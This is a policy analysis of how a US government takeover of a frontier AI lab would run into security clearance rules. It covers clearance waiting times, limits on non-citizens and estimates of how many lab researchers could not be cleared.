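# Security clearances and foreign researchers in a nationalized frontier AI project

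## What a government takeover would ask of a lab's staff

In a nationalized frontier AI project, the United States government would directly control the development of the most capable AI models and keep most of the work classified. No such project existed in December 2026. Private companies known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and recruit from all over the world. Anyone who works with classified information needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may have access to secrets up to a stated level. Only US citizens are eligible for one. A takeover would therefore shut out researchers who are not citizens but already know much of what the government wants to keep secret.

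### Ownership, compulsion and contract

The government could take control by owning a lab, by compelling it, or by becoming the only customer for its most advanced work. Full ownership would mean buying or seizing the company. American politicians discussed a milder form in 2026. In June President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a five percent stake in each of the leading AI companies. Critics in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) pointed to the government's existing stakes in Intel and US Steel. But a shareholder with five or ten percent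 cannot order a lab to classify its research or decide which employees may see it, so a stake of that size would not nationalize the lab.

The government would most likely compel a lab through the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other work when national defense needs them. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no government had used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Jerry McGinn, of the Center for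 Strategic and International Studies, expressed similar doubts in Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*. Within days Trump instead told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Ahmed's *Pentagon threatens to cut Anthropic off unless it drops AI guardrails* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). President Biden had already made a milder use of the act in a 2023 executive order that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, as the Associated Press noted, and Trump repealed that order at the start of his second term.

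Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that the same law also allows the president to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for defense. If that covers computing power, the government could leave every lab in private hands and still prevent frontier training outside its own project. She added that lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

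Contracts are the most familiar route. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic was the first of the four to win approval for classified use, according to KIOS's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026). Those contracts concern the military's use of models the companies have already built. A contract that amounted to nationalization would extend to the research itself, with secrecy rules in the terms for training the lab's next model.

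The route the government takes matters less to staff than it seems, because ownership, compulsion or an exclusive contract could each bring a lab's research, and the people who do it, under the same classification rules. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows officials to classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, since by statute they are secret from the moment anyone conceives them, but Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI. A lab's private research therefore cannot be classified while it stays private.

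Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched what those rules might look like in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted all research staff to hold clearances and work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. They would undergo "extreme personnel vetting", repeated integrity tests and constant monitoring. Each would see only part of the project, and they would have "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He admitted that he had no expertise in clearances and that his list was only a sample of what was needed. The list includes no estimate of how many people then working at the labs could meet these requirements or would agree to them.

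### What the secrecy would protect

Aschenbrenner named two things worth stealing, and they differ in whether a departing employee takes them along. The first is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights file has the model, without the money and years of work that went into it. Engineers can protect the file by cutting the data center off from the internet, encrypting the hardware, and requiring several people to approve any code that touches the weights. An employee who loses access to the file no longer has the weights.

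The need to secure model weights is the best-supported part of the case for a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse cited a RAND study finding that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner thought securing them would take years of preparation. Neither point depends on who the employees are, though the project would still need people to run the machines.

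Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished training methods and research findings that make one lab's models better than another's for the same money, are harder to protect. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year a lab can get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. On that trend, two years of unpublished methods are worth as much as a tenfold increase in chips, and four years are worth a hundredfold increase. These figures are one advocate's extrapolation of a single trend, and they assume that a rival has not found the same methods independently, though rivals often will have in a field with so many capable people. Even if the advantage is much smaller, the methods are worth protecting.

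Researchers carry much of this knowledge in their heads, for reasons that have little to do with careless security. The core of a new method may fit into a few sentences, but the team that developed it also learned which variants failed, which settings matter at large scale, and which promising result turned out to be a bug. Much of that is never written down, and a researcher who knows it can start again elsewhere without copying anything. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, and that a Chinese lab could hire any of them with "all the secrets in their head".

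He also gave the best reason for thinking the problem manageable. Quantitative trading firms depend on methods that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation, yet they keep their edge. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any particular breakthrough. If he is right, a project could concentrate its vetting on small groups. But a group of thirty would suffer seriously if it lost five people who could not get clearances, and those five would know the details of the breakthrough.

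Frontier models have changed since he wrote. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described models that write their companies' internal code and do more of the work with less supervision. As models take over research, some of the know-how presumably moves from researchers' heads into the weights and the project's records, which can be secured. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this has gone, and the people who direct the models still know what worked.

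### From classification to leak

The worry about a takeover is that classifying the research could cause the very transfer of knowledge to rival countries that classification is meant to prevent. Everyone who works on classified research would need a clearance, which takes months. Some researchers would spend those months away from the work. Others would be refused, or couldn't apply because they aren't citizens. Some of those waiting or excluded would take jobs elsewhere, a few of them abroad. They would leave the weights behind but still know the methods, which a lab in a rival country could gain by hiring them.

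To avoid losing staff who are waiting for clearances, the project could let them work before their investigations finish. But this would raise the chance of admitting an insider, a person with authorized access who misuses it. Information could therefore leak through people the takeover pushes out or people it lets in too quickly.

Each step in this argument could be wrong. The wait may be short for people the government badly wants. Excluded researchers may stay in the United States and do something else. Their knowledge may also become outdated, since the trend that lets a method give a threefold gain in its first year soon makes it ordinary. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the labs did almost no background checks, so a nationalized project would only need to leak less than they did to be an improvement. The later sections test these steps by examining the length of the wait, the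 number of people affected, what excluded scientists have done in the past, and who has passed on secrets.

### Citizens, permanent residents and foreign persons

Clearance rules and export law already sort a lab's employees by nationality, but they draw the line in different places. Clearance rules separate US citizens from foreign nationals, a term that includes permanent residents (green card holders). Export law uses the narrower term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum. Export law can apply even when the technology stays in the United States. Under the deemed export rule, if a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person in California, that counts as an export to the person's home country, and the company may need a license.

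Suppose a researcher from India has worked at a San Francisco lab for several years and received her green card two years ago. Under export law, the lab may show her controlled technology without a license, as it may her American colleagues. A teammate on a temporary work visa is a foreign person, so the lab has to check whether it needs a license for him. If the government classifies the team's research, neither of them can hold a clearance. At most, they could hope for a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified classified information. To become eligible for a clearance, she would need citizenship, and as a rule she must hold her green card for five years before applying for that, which leaves her about three years to wait. If she were already a naturalized citizen, she could apply for a clearance at once, though investigators would look at her ties abroad.

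Many technology companies have a technology control plan, a set of written rules on which employees may reach controlled technology and under what safeguards. A plan that follows export law gives permanent residents the same access as citizens, but security clearances generally require citizenship. A lab that prepared for a takeover by extending its plan would therefore begin with a list of affected staff that omitted permanent residents, including people who had been in the United States long enough to rise to senior positions.

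### The position in December 2026

A state AI project has had official backing since at least 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) quoted both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that the nuclear comparison misguides AI policy.

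The policy that followed has been much looser. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts and talk to companies and the public (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). A Justice Department task force followed on 5 November, with orders to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence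 Task Force*), but neither body runs a lab.

Calls for outright nationalization still come from commentators, while officials continue to discuss government stakes in companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026) described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), proposed using the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies without compensation. Adam Thierer had made the opposite case in June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which described such demands as something every technological revolution provokes. On 1 December, a newsletter item, The Capitalist's *Analyst*, relayed a Semafor report that the administration was discussing a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia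 but had made no formal approach.

As of early December the government had nationalized no frontier lab, and the latest news points toward regulation instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that several incoming leaders have promised investigations and AI bills. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress require independent audits and evaluators inside the labs, and that the government have the power to block training runs or releases. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) covered his proposals and similar appeals from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. A government with the powers he describes could stop a lab's work without classifying it, and the lab's foreign researchers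 would keep their access.

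## Clearance rules and waiting times

A lab that took on classified research under contract would need a clearance for the company and one for each employee who sees classified information. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for both and binds private companies that handle classified government information. Nobody at the lab could see classified material until the government had cleared the company. If the government bought the lab and put its staff on the federal payroll, the company's clearance would no longer matter, but the staff would still need their own because *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which governs personal clearances, covers both federal employees and contractors.

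### Clearing the company

A lab cannot apply for its own company-level approval, called a facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the lab and show that the lab needs classified information for a particular contract. According to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*, the lab then has 20 days to submit its founding documents, a chart of its owners, a signed security agreement, a form on foreign interests and a list of key managers. The lab sends these to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that also carries out most of the government's background investigations.

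The company's senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must each hold a clearance, so all three must be US citizens. A lab whose chief executive was a foreign national would ordinarily have to put someone else in formal charge of the cleared company.

DCSA also examines whether a foreign owner, lender or customer could steer the company. The remedy depends on how much power that party has. If a foreign fund holds a small stake with no right to a board seat, a board resolution that shuts the fund out of classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens. Google DeepMind would face a different obstacle because it is based in London, and only a company organized under American law and operating in the United States can hold a facility clearance. The government could clear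 Google, the parent company, but that would not help British researchers in the London office.

DCSA can process employees' clearances while it reviews the company, so the review doesn't have to lengthen the wait unless questions about the company's ownership are hard to resolve.

### One researcher's path to a clearance

A US-born research engineer who has never held a clearance cannot apply for one herself. Her lab must determine that she needs classified information to carry out its contract, and then ask the government to investigate her. Under NISPOM, companies must keep such requests to a minimum and may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A lab that expected a takeover could request clearances for the few people it needed to negotiate the contract, but not for its whole research staff as a precaution.

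She then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire on her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. She proves her citizenship, gives fingerprints, and agrees that investigators may obtain her bank, credit and travel records while she has access and for three years afterwards. The lab's security officer checks that the form is complete. Mistakes cause delays. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on the ClearedJobs blog, reports that 3.4 percent of packages were rejected at this stage in early 2026, losing an average of 12.5 days each.

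Investigators run automated record checks and, if necessary, interview the applicant's employers, neighbors, friends and family. A former CIA official said in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that his own clearance process took about six months and also included a polygraph.

An adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. Executive Order 12968 requires that "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security", so any doubt the file leaves counts against the applicant. An applicant who is denied can ask for the reasons and the documents behind them, reply in writing, and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

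A favorable decision makes a researcher eligible for access, but she cannot see classified information yet. She must first sign a nondisclosure agreement in front of a witness, and whoever controls the information must agree that she needs it for her work. She is then read in, which means she is briefed on a particular program and its rules. From then on she is under continuous vetting, which has largely replaced reinvestigations every five or so years. Computers check records on her for as long as she has the job and alert security staff to anything new, such as an arrest. An open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new program, and contractors complained to DCSA in 2026 that they could not find out how long the agency takes to resolve one.

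Investigators do a lighter check for Secret access and a fuller one for Top Secret. Officials mark information Secret if its release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Access to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, requires the Top Secret investigation plus separate permission from the agency responsible for the information, though it is not a level above Top Secret.

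The Energy Department uses its own names, L and Q, for clearances that include access to nuclear secrets. An L requires the same tier of investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q the same tier as Top Secret. The department runs the national laboratories and might well host a government AI project, but the criteria would be no easier for its staff, because its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* brought its standards into line with the national ones from January 2018.

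### The ceiling for non-citizens

Executive Order 12968 contains both the citizenship rule and an exception to it. An agency with compelling reasons may give a non-citizen limited access to classified information for a specific project, but only if the person has special expertise and investigators can properly examine the last ten years of the person's life. The agency may not show the person anything classified at a higher level than the government could release to the person's current country of citizenship.

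NISPOM is stricter for contractors. The non-citizen must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed, and there must be no suitable citizen readily available. Even then, a Limited Access Authorization does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence or nuclear weapons data. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the company must obtain a written disclosure decision or an export license before it applies. The applicant then undergoes the investigation used for Top Secret, although the authorization gives access to Secret material at most. If a project classified its main results as Top Secret, these rules would prevent even a British or Canadian researcher with rare skills from seeing them.

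The third condition, the releasability ceiling, creates the largest differences between foreign researchers. The Defense Security Cooperation University, which trains officials who deal with foreign militaries, teaches that controlled technology or information can be released abroad only if access is in the best interest of the United States and the recipient will protect the information adequately (DSCU, 2024). Some military secrets meet both requirements for Britain, a close intelligence partner. China meets neither in a project whose purpose is to keep American AI methods away from Chinese labs. The government gives its detailed disclosure policy only to officials who need it, so outsiders cannot look up the exact ceiling for each country, but for Chinese nationals it must be close to zero.

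The ceiling depends on citizenship, regardless of conduct. A Chinese citizen with a green card, a clean record and fifteen years in California would have the same ceiling as one who arrived last month. If the same researcher had become a Canadian citizen and given up Chinese citizenship, Canada's ceiling would apply. The ten-year condition is a further obstacle for recent arrivals. Someone who came from Hefei for a doctorate six years ago spent four of the last ten years in China, where American investigators can't interview the neighbors.

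The government could change all of this. An agency head may make exceptions to the conditions in the executive order to further "substantial national security interests", and a president could rewrite the order or have officials revise NISPOM. But an exception for Chinese nationals would have to come from the officials who classified the work to keep it from China.

Becoming a citizen is the surest route to a clearance, but it now takes longer. US citizenship approvals fell 72 percent in the first eight months of 2026, and the average wait reached nearly 13 months, according to the Hindustan Times' *US citizenship approvals plunge 72%; with staggering 13-month average wait time* (2026), which drew on a Washington Post report. For the Indian researcher with the two-year-old green card, 13 months for the citizenship application and eight for a Top Secret clearance would bring the whole wait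 close to five years.

### What adjudicators look for in citizens

Citizenship lets a researcher apply for a clearance, but many citizens at a frontier lab have backgrounds that take longer to check. Adjudicators across the government follow *SEAD 4*, a directive that the director of national intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent and that took effect in June 2017. Its thirteen guidelines, listed by the law firm Compass Rose Legal Group, cover topics including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs and the misuse of computers.

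Guideline B, foreign influence, would affect the most people at a lab. It covers foreign relatives and friends, as well as business, financial and property interests abroad, according to *Understanding Guideline B*, another ClearedJobs article. Henderson (2019), writing for a service that helps applicants, found that it most affects naturalized citizens, the children of immigrants, people who live with a foreign national, and people with close and continuing foreign contacts. Such ties do not disqualify anyone automatically. Adjudicators consider how close the tie is, which country it involves, and whether that country's government could use it to put pressure on the applicant. An engineer whose parents live in Toronto has little to explain. A naturalized engineer who calls her parents in Shanghai every week, and helped them buy their apartment, might or might not be cleared. The executive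 order forbids discrimination by national origin, but the fact that her parents live in China can still count against her.

The guideline also affects researchers with no family abroad. The engineer from Ohio has worked for four years with colleagues from India, China, France and Iran. She has shared a house with one of them and still climbs with another. She has to report such close friendships, and investigators may look into them. Clearances therefore take longer at a lab with an international staff, even for people whose own background is entirely American.

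Dual nationality does not by itself disqualify an applicant under Guideline C, which covers foreign preference. Adjudicators look at conduct, such as hiding the other citizenship or working for the other government. A 2017 commentary on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, criticized the guideline's drafters for using "preference" loosely to mean any attachment to another country, and suggested "foreign involvement" as a better term in one provision.

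At a San Francisco lab, drug use could keep more American staff from being cleared than dual nationality does. Cannabis is legal in California but still controlled under federal law, and agencies are not allowed to clear anyone who is currently an unlawful user. Past use does not always disqualify an applicant. Adjudicators consider how long ago it was, how often it happened, and whether the applicant has signed a promise to abstain. Lying about it on the form is usually worse than the use itself. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) warned in its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the standards may disqualify or deter useful people, especially in Silicon Valley. It recommended that agencies look back over fewer years, or waive the standards more often for low-risk experts.

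### Processing times in 2026

Official waiting times differ according to what they measure. For a lab, the relevant figures are DCSA's for contractors, which run from the start of a case to the decision. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave them for the last quarter of 2025, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. DCSA has since begun to report the average of all cases, and ClearanceJobs published the first of these figures after the quarter that ended in June 2026. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, gives much shorter times because it covers only the investigation. It also counts only the fastest 90 percent of cases, across government employees, soldiers and contractors.

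| Source | Period | What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearanceJobs | Oct–Dec 2025 | Contractors, whole process, fastest 90% | 156 days | 227 days |
| ClearanceJobs | Mid-2026 | Contractors, whole process, average of all cases | 197 days | 243 days |
| Performance Accountability Council | Apr–Jun 2026 | Investigation only, fastest 90% | 40 days | 60 days |

A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. For a Secret clearance, the same stages take 21, 59 and 117 days. Adjudication is now the longest stage at both levels. The older Top Secret figure of 227 days left out the slowest tenth of cases, so the rise to 243 does not show that the process slowed by 16 days.

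If the council's 60 days and the contractors' average of 97 covered the same population, the slowest tenth of Top Secret investigations would average about 430 days. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups differ. ClearanceJobs has pointed out that the council's government-wide figures include very many military recruits, most of whom are presumably young with short histories. A lab's staff are older and have more foreign ties, so more of them would probably be in the slow group.

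All of these figures are less reliable than they look. Ashley Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council gave 104 days for Secret clearances in one report and 92 days for the same quarter in the next, without mentioning the change. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, which found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate and a third of it off by more than 20 percent. The figures still seem to be the right order of magnitude. Homeland Security Newswire's article cites another GAO report, which found that the fastest 90 percent of first-time Top Secret cases took 206 days on average in early 2025, against a goal of 114.

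The backlog fell steeply and then rose again. The Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) put it at about 117,000 cases at the end of 2025, down 56 percent since January of that year. The council's *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) put it at 100,696 at the end of March. In the following quarter it passed 152,000. The council attributed the increase to a surge of requests from the military and other agencies and to alerts from continuous vetting, which increased the number of open cases they generated from 9,000 to 27,000. These alerts will continue, because everyone the government clears becomes a source of future ones.

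DCSA expects artificial intelligence to speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using it for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. This could shorten record checks considerably. It would save less time on interviews, or on judgments about, for example, an applicant's parents in Shanghai, unless the government were willing to let AI make those judgments too.

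LawAI's report is the closest study of how quickly the government could bring outside AI experts into secret work. It covers a sudden crisis in which agencies need such people within days or weeks. It found that even the faster hiring routes routinely took three to six months. A Secret clearance typically took several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information took from six months to over a year. A takeover would avoid some of the hiring delay because the researchers would already be in their jobs, but they would still have to wait for clearances.

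### The delay for 2,000 researchers

Suppose that the government takes over a lab on 1 January and that 2,000 of its researchers are citizens without clearances. The lab submits all their cases that day, and nobody may do classified work until the final decision. A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average, or about eight months, so the group would spend about 16,000 of its 24,000 person-months that year waiting, or two thirds. If Secret clearances were enough, the average wait would be six and a half months and the total about 13,000 person-months. The researchers could still do unclassified research while they waited, and interim clearances would reduce the restricted time. Researchers who are not citizens would add to these totals.

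The sum assumes that the government starts every case at once. If it can start only a limited number each month, the rest must wait. With a limit of 500 a month, the last cases start after four months and the average researcher loses an extra two months. The table applies several illustrative limits and counts at most twelve months per researcher, because later months fall in the second year.

| Lab cases the government can start per month | Top Secret: person-months of restricted work | Secret: person-months of restricted work |
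|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16,000 (67% of the year) | 13,000 (54%) |
| 1,000 | 18,000 (75%) | 15,000 (62%) |
| 500 | 20,000 (83%) | 17,000 (71%) |
| 200 | 22,400 (93%) | 21,000 (87%) |

At 200 cases a month, the classified project would have almost none of these researchers at work in its first year. DCSA as a whole is unlikely to face a limit that tight, since 2,000 cases would add little more than one percent to its backlog. The limit is more plausible for the staff these cases would need most, such as investigators who can do interviews around San Francisco and adjudicators used to judging foreign ties.

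The government could also give the lab priority, and a president who had just taken over a frontier lab would surely want to. But wanting faster clearances has not been enough elsewhere. In September 2026, the federal cyber defense agency CISA was rebuilding its workforce after cuts and still had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If priority brought Top Secret cases down to the government's goal of 75 days, the 2,000 researchers would still lose about 4,900 person-months, a fifth of the first year. The last complete government-wide average, for the summer of 2025, was 220 days.

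## How many researchers could not or would not be cleared

The 2,000 researchers in that calculation were all citizens, who could at least apply. A frontier lab also employs people who cannot, but outsiders don't know how many. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) acknowledged that company-level figures are not public. Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reported that "many" of Anthropic's employees were foreign nationals when a government order cut the company's foreign staff off from its newest models in June 2026. An estimate has to start from studies of professors, conference authors and new graduates, and then allow for how a lab's staff differ from them.

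### Whom the studies counted

Commentators often say that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. The figure comes from *Voices of Innovation* (2023), a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The report listed the top 100 authors at American institutions between 2010 and 2021 by number of AI papers, by citations, and by h-index, which combines the two. The three overlapping lists contained 217 people, of whom at least 152 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The largest groups came from China (50), India (14), the United Kingdom (10) and Taiwan (9).

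This share is a poor guide to who works at a lab. It includes anyone who attended high school or took a degree outside the country, so an American-born professor with an Oxford master's would raise it. About 74 percent of the 217 worked at universities, and most were late in their careers or retired. CSET had no data on citizenship, but it thought that most of the foreign-born had probably arrived before 2010, long enough ago for many of them to have become citizens.

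Another widely quoted figure is that 38 percent of AI researchers at American institutions have a first degree from China. It comes from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo looked up the careers of people with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treated the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) spelled out the percentages from MacroPolo's charts: 38 percent of those working at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37 percent had one from the United States. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a sample of 186 papers by 867 authors, including students and academics, with a margin of error of 7 percent, so the one-point gap between the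 two groups is not meaningful.

The 38 percent is best read as covering authors at American institutions in 2022, though some later accounts describe it differently. Just Security applied it to everyone who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences, wherever they worked, and added that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work at American institutions. The same numbers appear on a web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled version 3.0, at an address that also hosts MacroPolo's archive. The page is probably unreliable, because MacroPolo's staff announced when it closed that they would publish nothing new on the site, and because the numbers conflict with the original studies. People with Chinese first degrees made up 47 percent of all NeurIPS authors in 2022, so 38 percent in 2024 would mean a steep fall that no other count shows.

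The Economist later applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers from the December 2025 conference, with almost 4,000 authors. Half of the authors had begun their careers in China. Among those at American institutions, roughly 35 percent had a Chinese first degree and about as many had an American one, a mix that had hardly changed since 2022.

Conference authorship probably overstates the Chinese share of frontier lab staff, because Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while the labs keep much of their work secret. The Economist also counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 model, including marketing, design and leadership staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The Chinese share can be much higher on small elite teams. Seven of the first 11 researchers whom Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China,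 and all 11 were immigrants, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

Only one of these studies, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), measured citizenship directly, and it covered students. It found that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates from American universities.

| Source | People counted | What the study measured | Share |
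|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading researchers at US institutions, 2010–2021 | Birth or education abroad | 70% |
| MacroPolo | Authors at US institutions, NeurIPS 2022 | First degree outside the US | 63% |
| The Economist | Authors at US institutions, NeurIPS 2025 | First degree outside the US | about 65% |
| The Economist | 483 contributors to GPT-5 | Any degree from China | 15% |
| White House | AI-relevant PhD graduates of US universities | Not a US citizen | nearly half |

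### From foreign-born to non-citizen

Whether a lab's foreign-born researchers have become citizens depends mostly on when they arrived. A student who comes from China for a five-year doctorate and then joins a lab would become a citizen about 15 years after arriving. CSET put the wait for a common type of skilled-worker green card at about four years for Chinese applicants, and she would then have to hold the card for five years and spend about a year on the citizenship application. At the end of 2026, only people who came before about 2012 would have finished this path. For Indian applicants, the green card alone took at least 11 years by late 2022, which stretches the path to at least 22 years. Marriage to an American or a green card for extraordinary ability can shorten it. Some Chinese researchers who could apply for citizenship put it off because China doesn't recognize dual nationality.

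The share of researchers who are non-citizens is the foreign-born share multiplied by the fraction of foreign-born researchers who have not become citizens. There is no published figure for that fraction among AI researchers, so each of the two estimates below uses an assumed value.

The high estimate uses CSET's figure of 70 percent for the foreign-born share and assumes that only one in five of those researchers has become a citizen, which would fit a young staff who mostly came for doctorates in the past 12 years or so.

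The low estimate starts by reducing the 70 percent. If few of the marketing and design staff among the GPT-5 contributors had Chinese degrees, the share of researchers with Chinese degrees might have been 20 percent, which is four sevenths of the 35 percent among conference authors. Applying the same ratio to 70 percent gives 40 percent. This assumes that a lab also has proportionally fewer people from every other foreign country, which is probably wrong and makes the estimate deliberately low. The estimate then assumes that half of the foreign-born have become citizens, which would require many staff in their late thirties or older.

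| Assumption or result | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born share of research staff in the US | 40% | 70% |
| Share of the foreign-born who have become citizens | 50% | 20% |
| Non-citizens as a share of research staff | 20% | 56% |
| Non-citizens per 1,000 researchers | 200 | 560 |

Figures on doctorates provide a check that does not depend on birthplace. Around 90 percent of international AI PhDs stay in the country at first, and more than 80 percent stay for at least five years, according to CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work*. Suppose 48 of every 100 new graduates are non-citizens, 80 percent of those are still in the country after five years, and none has become a citizen by then. If all 52 citizens also stay, non-citizens are 38 of the 90 who remain, or about 42 percent. Engineers without doctorates probably lower a lab's overall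 non-citizen share, and people hired from foreign universities raise it. About 40 percent is a reasonable central guess for research staff, though it could easily be wrong by ten points.

Recent visa applications suggest that the share of non-citizens is rising at some labs. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's certified applications for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63, while Google's fell 64 percent. An application may not produce a new employee, but everyone hired this way is a non-citizen. However, Fortune (2026) cited a Stanford report that found an 89 percent drop since 2017 in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States. Fewer arrivals would eventually lower the share of non-citizens, but the people who came in earlier years will take a long time to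 naturalize.

Even at the low estimate, most teams would be disrupted. If 20 percent of a lab's researchers were non-citizens, spread randomly, a team of ten would have an 11 percent chance of including none (0.8 to the tenth power). At 40 percent, the chance falls to about half of one percent. Real teams are not random, and some would be mostly American. Still, the project could keep very few of its existing teams together.

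The releasability ceiling would leave Chinese nationals with almost no chance of a Limited Access Authorization. Chinese researchers made up a third of the foreign group in CSET's study and three fifths in MacroPolo's. Applying the smaller fraction to the low estimate and the larger to the high one gives about 70 to 340 Chinese nationals per 1,000 researchers. The GPT-5 count suggests that OpenAI, at least, is well below the upper end.

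### Foreign researchers have mostly stayed

A researcher who loses access to classified work may still stay in the United States, and the best evidence on established Chinese researchers there shows that most have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed up on MacroPolo's original sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had first degrees from China and worked at American institutions that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

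Few of these 100 people left, even though the period included the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. CSET found that people in its older group stayed at a similar rate. About 87 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated in that group still had an American post in September 2022, though some also had one abroad.

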